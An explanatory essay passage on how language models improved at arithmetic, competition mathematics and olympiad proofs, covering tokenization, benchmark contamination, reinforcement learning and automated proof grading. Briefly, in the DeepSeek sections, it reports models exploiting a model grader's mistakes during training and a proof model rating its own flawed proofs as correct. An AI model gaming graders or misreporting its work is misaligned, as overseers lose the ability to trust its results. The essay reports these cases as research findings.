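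Changes in layout also affected GPT-5. A user in the forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* gave its chat version the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11 and got the right answer about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line, but about 10% when it was on three. The United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that GPT-5 in Microsoft 365 solved 10.9 = x + 10.11 as −0.21 in one of two modes, when the correct answer is 0.79. In the forum thread, when the model was told to write all numbers with the same number of decimal places, it computed 5.90 − 5.11 and got the right answer. This is a good fix but poor evidence about the cause, because it removes the ambiguity whether that comes from the tokens or from the rule.

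### Models that read bytes

The structural fix is to drop the tokenizer and give the network the text's bytes. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so the model receives "strawberry" as ten separate inputs and no longer has to recall its spelling. In Liao and Shi's rhyme test, probes on ByT5-small, a byte model with 300 million weights, scored 80.1%, while probes on GPT-Neo, a token model nine times as large, scored 72.4%. The two models differ in other ways too, so bytes may not account for the whole gap.

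The main drawback of using bytes instead of tokens is the extra computation. At four characters per token, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes 4,000 bytes, so a model that writes one byte per pass needs four times as many passes. The computation for attention grows even more, because in a standard network every position draws on all earlier ones. The number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, rises about sixteenfold, from 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to 8 million for 4,000 bytes. According to Rabe and colleagues, models that read characters can match or beat token models trained on the same data, but need far more computation.

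In newer designs, the network itself groups bytes into longer patches, which reduces the computation needed. Rabe and colleagues consider these designs promising but too complex to be a safe choice for a large training run, where a failure would be expensive. Hou and colleagues say that models without tokens still struggle with character-level tasks. Reading bytes would also not remove the difficulty of counting from the end of a list.

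Leading models therefore still use tokenizers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, and Gemini and Grok into five. In September 2026, token counts for two Claude models were still consistent with a tokenizer that groups digits in threes. Models trained on ordinary tokens can also work with separate letters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that they can rebuild whole words internally from single characters. So when a task requires letters, a developer can split up only the words that matter and leave the rest in ordinary tokens, which keeps the input short.

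### The cost of spelling things out

Large reasoning models have largely overcome their trouble with reading keystrokes, maps and boards, as they did with letter counting. They still have trouble with exact ciphers, aligned tables and Greek rhyme, and the decimal error still depended on wording in GPT-5. The improvements required much longer outputs. GPT-5 used about 46 times as many tokens as GPT-4 on keystrokes and 25 times as many on Gomoku. A byte model would process about four times as many units as a token model, but it would do so for every text, including the great majority that don't need to be spelled out.

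GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much more than reasoning. The results for OpenAI's o4-mini isolate its effect better, because Hou and colleagues ran the same model with a high and a low reasoning budget:

| Task | Correct, high budget | Tokens | Correct, low budget | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 97% | 15,259 | 42% | 2,310 |
| Tables with aligned columns | 59% | 23,276 | 34% | 2,436 |
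| Ciphers | 38% | 24,118 | 14% | 3,404 |
| Hiding digits of card and phone numbers | 88% | 3,563 | 86% | 895 |
| Keystrokes, both exercises | 97% | 1,997 | 95% | 676 |

On the last two tasks, most of the extra tokens were wasted. On diagonal lines, doing without them reduced the number of correct answers by more than half.

Small models often gain nothing from the extra writing. A reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, used 2,839 tokens per question about one kind of game map and got 11% right, while the ordinary version used 41 tokens and got 29%. When Hou and colleagues forced the reasoning version to think for a set length on DNA and protein sequences, its score peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then fell as it began introducing new mistakes.

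## Competition problems with a checkable final answer

Writing out the steps made models better at spelling and arithmetic, but in the first tests on competition mathematics it made them worse. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, and models got fewer of them right when they wrote out a solution first than when they answered at once. The written solutions were usually coherent and on topic, but wrong.

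The MATH dataset consists of problems graded only on the final number or expression. In one of them, a boy called Tom owns six marbles. Three are yellow and look exactly alike, and the others are red, green and blue. The model must work out how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, because he can take two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours. The model puts its answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the key, so nobody has to read the working. The program treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer.

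The best model of 2021 solved 6.9% of the test problems, and the largest GPT-3 solved 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

### Two predictions about MATH

Hendrycks and colleagues warned that larger models alone would not solve MATH. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to score 40%. They considered this impractical and called for new algorithms.

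In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of the MATH dataset, set up a contest with prize money for professional forecasters. As Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, the forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by mid-2025. The second figure surprised Steinhardt, who thought most people would score below 50%. But the best score on 30 June 2022 was already 50.3%, from a paper published that day. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 score. The group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

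The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They took PaLM, Google's general language model, and trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas intact. The largest PaLM, with 540 billion weights, had scored 8.8% on MATH. After the extra training, it scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem, writing out its steps and using no tools. The team then had it write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Majority voting works because a model can go wrong in many ways, so its wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

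Even with a single attempt, Minerva far exceeded the forecast. The warning about scale was more accurate. At 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size, a model as large as PaLM should have scored about 10%, close to its actual 8.8%. The comparison is rough, since the GPT-2 models had extra mathematical training and PaLM did not. The smallest Minerva, with about 8 billion weights, scored 14.1%, beating PaLM, a general model more than sixty times its size. The forecasters had mainly underestimated what suitable training data and repeated attempts could do.

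A year later the best score was 69.6%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). It came from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics, again by majority vote, and this time it was slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast. The GPT-4 team had the model solve MATH's training problems, then trained it on the solutions that reached the correct answer. The team did this only to make the model lay out its steps in a regular format, but Steinhardt suspects that it also made the model more accurate.

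### From MATH to AIME

As scores on MATH rose, developers increasingly reported results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for students who did well in an earlier round. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026*, the exam has 15 problems, lasts three hours and requires a whole number from 0 to 999 for each answer. A random guess is therefore right about once in a thousand tries. The exam has two versions a year, so models are usually tested on 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

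Such answers are easy to check, but also easy to search for with a computer. A commenter on Steinhardt's second post points out that a short program can often try all 1,000 possible answers, which tests programming rather than mathematical problem-solving. GPT-4 scored 69.6% on MATH without code execution and, soon afterward, 84.3% with it.

The AIME scores in the following table come from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and from two papers by the MathArena project, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI itself reported the score for o1.

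| Date | Model | Test | Correct | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | MATH | 6.9% | One |
| June 2022 | Minerva | MATH | 33.6% | One |
| June 2022 | Minerva | MATH | 50.3% | Majority vote of 64 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, further trained | MATH | 69.6% | Majority vote |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | AIME 2024 | 9.3% | Average of several |
| December 2024 | o1 | AIME 2024 | 79.2% | Not given |
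| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 79.8% | Average of 64 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 95.0% | Average of 4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AIME 2026 | 97% | Average of 4 |

Scores dropped in 2024 because the test was harder. GPT-4o got 9.3% on AIME but 74.6% on a sample of 500 MATH problems, where o1 got 96.4%. Averaging over several attempts is also stricter than taking a majority vote, which can hide occasional mistakes.

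By 2026 AIME could no longer separate the leading models. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on it, getting three or four answers wrong in 120 attempts, and scored the same on the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest. Vals AI, a testing company, has stopped running AIME on new models. The last ranking on its *AIME* page, from April 2026, has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 98.13%.

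### Rewarding correct answers

The large improvement between GPT-4o and o1 came with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, so the DeepSeek report is the best public account of the method.

The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, as it would be for letter counting. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, each with its own chain of thought.

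DeepSeek's algorithm, called group relative policy optimization, judges each solution against the others in its group. For solution i in a group of G, it computes the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the solution's reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose that the model makes eight attempts at the marble problem, and that two of them end in 7. The rewards are then two ones and six zeros:

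- The mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
- Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Training pushes each correct attempt up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong attempt down. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rarer successes count for more. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

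The advantages enter the quantity that training maximises, which is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D

Here ρᵢ is the probability the adjusted model gives solution i, divided by the probability before the adjustment. If a correct attempt at the marble problem becomes 10% more likely, ρᵢ is 1.1 and the first term rises from 1.73 to 1.90. The "clip" part keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes any benefit from making a good solution more than 1 + ε times as likely in one update. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

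An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict the model's expected reward. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a great deal of memory and computation.

DeepSeek deliberately used a program to check answers. A second language model could grade a wider range of work, but Guo and colleagues found that during long training runs models learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes. In one experiment, a model's score from a helpfulness grader kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. They also left out proof problems, because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

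The program checks only the final answer, so training rewards a flawed argument that happens to reach the right answer as much as a valid one. Tests have the same limitation. Lewkowycz and colleagues, for example, counted Minerva's solutions as correct whenever the final answer matched, regardless of the reasoning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's clearest demonstration was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model made before DeepSeek-R1. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek's data for this kind of training included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and contests, along with programming, science and logic problems. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

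Its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, cutting its errors by 74%. With majority voting, it reached 86.7%. The first version of the report gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and some later papers, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), repeat the older number. The run took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

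The model's solutions also became much longer during training, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model rechecked its work more often. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy on AIME jumped.

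The company's main model, DeepSeek-R1, was a second example, with a smaller improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for DeepSeek-R1 the company first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions. That model scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and later stages raised it to 79.8%.

These comparisons are unusually good evidence about the cause. The model had the same number of weights and the same pretraining before and after reinforcement learning, so neither a larger model nor more pretraining data can explain the gain. The comparisons don't show whether the training gave the model new abilities or made it better at using abilities it already had. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, including web pages with answers written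 by OpenAI's models.

### Memorised problems

Models may do well on these contests because their training data included the solutions. People post and discuss AIME problems and answers online soon after students sit the exam. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on text from as late as July 2024, several months after AIME 2024.

DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of its training data by deleting any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For reinforcement learning, it used mathematics problems only from contests held before 2023. But Guo and colleagues admit that their filter can't catch reworded problems, so some contamination may have remained.

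Memorised answers probably do not explain most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gain. The base model had read the same text and scored only 15.6%. Reinforcement learning might have taught the model to recall answers more reliably, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, which took place after the pretraining data ended. GPT-4o scored 10.8% on the same contest.

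MathArena, a project run by researchers in Zurich and Sofia, tests models on contests as soon as they are public, to reduce the chance that the models have trained on the problems. The researchers copy out the new problems, check them for typing errors and run each model four times on every problem, usually within hours or days of the contest. A program compares the answers with the key, a language model also judges them, and a person checks any disagreement between the two. The public leaderboard marks models released after the contest, since their training data might include the problems.

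Balunovic and colleagues used these results to estimate how much contamination had raised scores on AIME 2024. The 2024 and 2025 exams might have differed in difficulty, so they used human contestants' scores to adjust for this. In a hypothetical example, if students at a certain rank scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should have scored about 60% in 2024.

Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than this adjustment predicted. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored nearly 60 points higher. The differences between the two years were much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

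So the objection is partly right. Contamination probably inflated many published scores on AIME 2024, and a model that scored 80% may have scored only 60 to 70% without it. But that is still far above GPT-4o's 9.3%, and models continued to improve on newer contests. On HMMT 2025, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%, while GPT-5 scored 88.3%, compared with 66.8% for the top 1% of human contestants.

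Even new contests can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found similar ones for 8 of the 30 in AIME and 1 of the 30 in HMMT. Most were easy and made little difference to the results. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5 came out six months after the February contests, so the project attaches its warning to the model's scores. The same applies to GPT-5.5 and the February 2026 contests.

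Some researchers alter known problems instead of waiting for new ones. Balunovic and colleagues consider this a weaker check, because the altered problem usually calls for the same line of reasoning as the original. This criticism doesn't apply to altering a problem so that it has no solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes BrokenArXiv, a test that takes true statements from new mathematics papers and makes them false, for example by reversing the direction of an implication. The model is told to prove the false statement and passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it.

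GPT-5.5 passed in 71.7% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4.5%. Gemini and Claude had averaged 85.8% and 78.3% on final-answer contests. The statements were too recent for the models to have memorised, so these failures suggest a different weakness. One plausible cause is that training on final-answer problems gives a model no practice in rejecting a question, since every problem in the set comes with an answer.

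### How far the collapse extends

GPT-4o got 90.7% of AIME 2024 wrong in May 2024, and GPT-5.5 got 3% of AIME 2026 wrong less than two years later, a 97% reduction in errors. The two exams differ, but any effect of contamination would have been to help GPT-4o on the older one. Progress on the MATH benchmark was slower. The error rate of the best models fell from 93.1% in March 2021 to 30.4% in June 2023, a reduction of 67% in 27 months. Developers were clearly targeting this weakness, since Google and DeepSeek both trained their models on mathematics to improve at it.

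The improvement holds up well, though not perfectly, on fresh problems. It holds up less well on altered problems when the alteration makes the problem impossible and the model has to notice this. That is a real gap, but noticing that a problem is impossible is a different skill from solving a sound one.

Models still get some harder problems wrong. The research group Epoch AI rated contest problems, including olympiad problems that require proofs, by difficulty. Public models of the GPT-5 period solved more than 95% of those rated up to 5, while GPT-5 solved just over 67% of those rated 6 to 7. MathArena's researchers compiled an even harder set, Apex, of 12 final-answer problems that GPT-5 and three other leading models had failed in all four of their attempts in August 2025. By May 2026 the best score on Apex was 80%. All 12 problems were public by then, so memorisation may have contributed.

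Hidden tools probably don't explain these scores. MathArena doesn't let models run code on AIME or HMMT, though it does on some of its other tests, such as a set of programming puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, which could not use a calculator or a search engine, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

The collapse depends on a large reasoning budget. Without a long chain of thought, GPT-4o got 9.3% on AIME 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 got 39.2%. MathArena leaves non-reasoning models off its main leaderboard because they consistently do worse than reasoning models. Its 2026 results for GPT-5.5 come from the model's "xhigh" reasoning setting, which cost an average of $1.26 per problem across the project's tests. They don't show how well the model would do if it had to answer in a few hundred tokens.

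## Olympiad proofs from 2024 to 2026

A flawed argument that reaches the right number earns full credit on AIME but almost nothing at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants have to prove their answers. They get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Experts mark each solution from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top 8% win gold medals. According to Epoch AI, four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and the other years required five.

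The third problem of 2025 shows how little the final answer counts. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers such that, for all a and b,

f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^(f(a))

Contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) is never larger than c·n. The answer is 4, but writing only "4" would earn at most one point out of seven. The remaining points are for proving that no such function exceeds 4n and that one of them reaches 4n.

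One step in the proof by OpenAI's 2025 model shows that f(n) is always a power of 2, unless f(n) = n for every n. The model had already shown that, outside this exception, f(r) = 1 for every odd prime r. If such an r divided f(n), it would also divide rⁿ − 1, because the condition with a = n and b = r implies that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1. But r also divides rⁿ, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible.

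A grader has to check that each step follows from the earlier ones and that no case is missing. A program with an answer key can't do that, because a problem can have many valid proofs. The organisers' guide to the last problem of 2024 contains seven different solutions, and none resembles the one that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found. A gap can also lose a proof most of its points. The marking guidelines in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) give 7 points for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor slips, and only 1 for substantial partial progress.

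### Formal proofs in 2024

In 2024, Google DeepMind avoided the grading problem by having its systems write proofs in formal languages. AlphaProof used Lean, in which a program can check every step. The program accepts any valid proof, whatever its approach, so AlphaProof could produce and test proofs in bulk without a human reader. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that such systems depended heavily on this checking, both to generate training data and to search for proofs. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry in its own formal language.

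AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at IMO 2024 and scored 28 points, one short of gold. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledge that, unlike human contestants, the systems needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages first and took two to three days of computation.

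AlphaProof's best result was on the sixth problem, which almost no contestant solved. But Epoch AI found its method uninteresting. AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had worked through a long list of cases, whereas a human would establish general facts about the function in the problem and build on them. The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and neither seems to have a solution that works through cases in this way.

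### Public models in 2025

Chatbots write proofs in ordinary mathematical English, which Lean can't check, so the MathArena project recruited people to grade them. In spring 2025 it tested public models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO and helps select the American team, and none reached 25%. The models could solve the first and fourth problems, the easiest on each day, but not the other four. On AIME 2024, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had already scored almost 80%.

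Training that rewards only correct final answers explains much of this difference. Shao, Luo and colleagues report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs. The models also judged proofs poorly, often accepting ones with obvious flaws.

When MathArena tested public models on the IMO problems of July 2025, the best scored under 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The models scored this low even though each one wrote 32 solutions for every graded answer and chose among them in a knockout tournament that it judged itself.

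### The two gold-level scores of July 2025

In the same month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had each scored 35 out of 42. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. They wrote their proofs in natural language, without tools and within the contest's time limits.

The cutoff for gold was also 35, so one point less from the graders would have meant silver. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had entered officially. The IMO coordinators who mark the students' work graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former IMO gold medallists review its model's proofs. In a post reprinted in Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think Achieves Gold at International Math Olympiad*, Thang Luong, who led Google's work, objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the IMO's own marking guideline,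 which is not public.

Google's certification may have been less rigorous than it sounds. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of that year's coordinators recalls company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. When coordinators mark students' proofs, they follow a confidential marking scheme and consult one another to keep the marks consistent. According to SpaceDaily, the IMO's president also cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

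These objections cast more doubt on the conditions than on the proofs. Both companies published their solutions, so any mathematician can check them. One reader in the discussion of the coordinator's account went through the answers to three problems and expected all three to get full marks, despite some wordiness.

Google disclosed more than OpenAI about its preparation. Its model was a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and can combine them before answering. Google clearly targeted the contest. It trained the model further with reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. The solutions and tips may have made little difference, since Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher at the company, said that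 a Deep Think system without the IMO material reached the same score.

OpenAI described its model as a general-purpose reasoning system and published nothing about its training data. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used IMO-specific context. It could still have trained the model on proofs in general, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI had targeted this weakness.

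### Training a model to grade proofs

People can grade proofs reliably, but they can't grade millions of them. A team of mathematicians that tested AI on research-level problems paid experts to grade the answers over two days of intensive review at Harvard. One organiser told Scientific American that the work was "kind of a painful, thankless task". DeepSeek's earlier mathematics training had involved about five million attempts, so a developer who wants to reward good proofs on that scale needs an automatic grader.

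DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek published in November 2025, is a well-documented example of how to build one. The company collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek then trained a model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its score. Answers in the right format earned the reward

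R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's.

A verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 gets this reward in full even when the fault it reports doesn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward became R_score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, which lowered the reward for invented faults. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings. The verifier's accuracy at predicting the mathematicians' scores stayed the same.

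With the verifier as grader, DeepSeek could train a model to write proofs. Shao and colleagues found that this model, when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the model's assessment of its own work, which combines the accuracy of its predicted score with the meta-verifier's rating. Suppose that the model writes a proof that deserves 0:

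- If it claims that the proof is correct, both parts are 0 and so is the total.
- If it gives itself 0 and describes the faults accurately, it earns 0.24.
- If it finds the faults, repairs them all and recognises that the new proof is correct, it earns 1.

The model thus gains something by admitting an error and about four times as much by fixing it.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. At first, mathematicians labelled these with the help of several verifier reports. In the last two rounds of training, models did all the labelling. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported fault. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports, and a 1 if it confirmed none. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases.

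The finished model used a similar procedure to solve hard problems. It began with 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. For each of the 64 best proofs, it then selected eight reports from these checks, favoring reports of faults, and wrote one revised proof per report. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

Repeated checking can make an unreliable grader much more useful. If a single check finds a certain flaw only 5% of the time, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is

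0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.04

The 5% figure is invented, and so is the assumption that the checks are independent. If the verifier doesn't recognise a certain kind of error, running it 64 times won't catch that error.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, according to mathematicians who graded the proofs for DeepSeek. On the 2024 Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These problems were already public when the model came out, so contamination may have helped. But the results show that a developer can train a model to write proofs without Lean or an answer key.

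### Reliability or new ability

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the two gold-level scores revealed little new ability, because the problems were either unusually easy or unusually hard. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. On his scale, an easy IMO problem rates about 5 and a "brutal" one rates 50.

| Problem | Area | Rating | Result for both companies' models |
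|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

The first five problems of the 2025 IMO were all rated 25 or lower for difficulty. Only one other IMO since 2000 has had at least five problems rated that low. AI systems had already solved harder problems: AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30. Solving the first five therefore revealed little. Failing the sixth also revealed little, because it was far harder than anything a system had solved.

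On this view, the improvement was in reliability. Each company submitted one proof per problem, and none of its five proofs had a logical gap. If a model has an 80% chance of proving each problem correctly, its chance of proving all five is 33% (0.8⁵). At 96% per problem, that chance is 82%, so a moderate gain on each problem can turn an occasional success into a likely one.

Huang and Yang's work with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, supports this view. They got the model to solve the same five problems by having it repeatedly check and revise its proofs. They did not train it further, so much of the ability must already have been there. However, some of their prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to use induction on the first problem.

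The ratings are a weak point in the argument because they measure difficulty for people. The first problem was the easiest for humans, but no public model solved it in MathArena's test. Solving it depends on seeing that one of the lines in a diagram must run along a side of a triangle. A person can then remove that line to get a smaller version of the same problem. The companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same point. Epoch AI suggests that they only needed more time to find this longer route, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

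The result also surprised the article's author. A few weeks before the contest, he had put the chance that a language model would solve three problems at 60%, and the chance that one would solve the third or sixth problem or show real creativity at only 5%. Two models then solved the third. It was much easier than a typical third problem, so his argument about ability still holds, but the models' reliability had clearly improved faster than he expected.

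### Full marks in 2026

At IMO 2026, held in Shanghai in July, seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, and so did several AI systems. Who marked the AI systems' proofs varied a great deal:

| System | Score | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Not stated in Huawei's announcement as reported |
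| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Experts working for Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 42 | An AI model, with its audits reviewed by three past IMO medallists |

According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, a model from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, was the first AI model to get a perfect score at the maths Olympiad. The company told AFP, whose report appeared in The Standard, that the rules banned human intervention and that it submitted the solutions to the organisers for grading. Firms received the problems only after the students had sat the exam.

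NVIDIA's system officially scored 30, one point above the cutoff for gold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on the third and sixth. Moshkov and colleagues, who built it, largely followed DeepSeek's method. Three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round, and two of them checked every proof eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it the top score. If no proof passed, the system revised the best ones, for up to eight rounds.

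Model graders can also make the same mistake, as they did with NVIDIA's system. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both put its total at about 32, two points too high. The whole difference came from the third and sixth problems, where both gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point from the official graders. This is only two proofs from one system, but repeated checking can't remove this kind of error because the checks don't fail independently.

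So it matters who graded the companies' own tests. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 solve each problem four times without tools, and three other models judged all 24 proofs correct. Two of these judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had rarely noticed when they were given false statements to prove in the BrokenArXiv test. Grading with a marking scheme is easier, though, and Anthropic had checked the schemes against published solutions. More convincingly, human experts marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

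Deedy Das, an investor, said on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four leading models, including one from OpenAI and one from China's Moonshot AI, and that each had scored 42. AFP reported his test without saying who marked the answers, so the test adds little to the other results.

A more careful test, reported in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), had mixed results. It ran five models on problems published after their training data ended, and a proof got 7 points only if it included every essential step. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn, which runs a model in a long loop. The other four models scored higher in AutoFyn than in their developers' agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gained two points, and the open model GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 to 32. But the weaker models failed the third problem in all 18 runs.

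The third problem is useful for testing Epoch AI's argument against the new results. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 384 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. A model that is merely unreliable should therefore solve a problem eventually if it tries often enough and can recognise a good proof. NVIDIA's system wrote hundreds of proofs of the third problem, and its score didn't improve even when the search continued past the deadline. Claude Opus 5 solved the same problem in all four of its attempts, according to the model judges, and a gap that large looks like a difference in ability rather than reliability.

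Epoch AI could be right about 2025, but a year later models had gone well beyond what that contest could measure. The 2026 problems also seem to have been harder for human contestants, since the cutoff for gold fell from 35 to 29. Full marks don't establish that the new proofs are creative, because a brute-force proof can also earn them. Epoch AI would judge creativity by reading the proofs closely, as it did with AlphaProof's solution in 2024.

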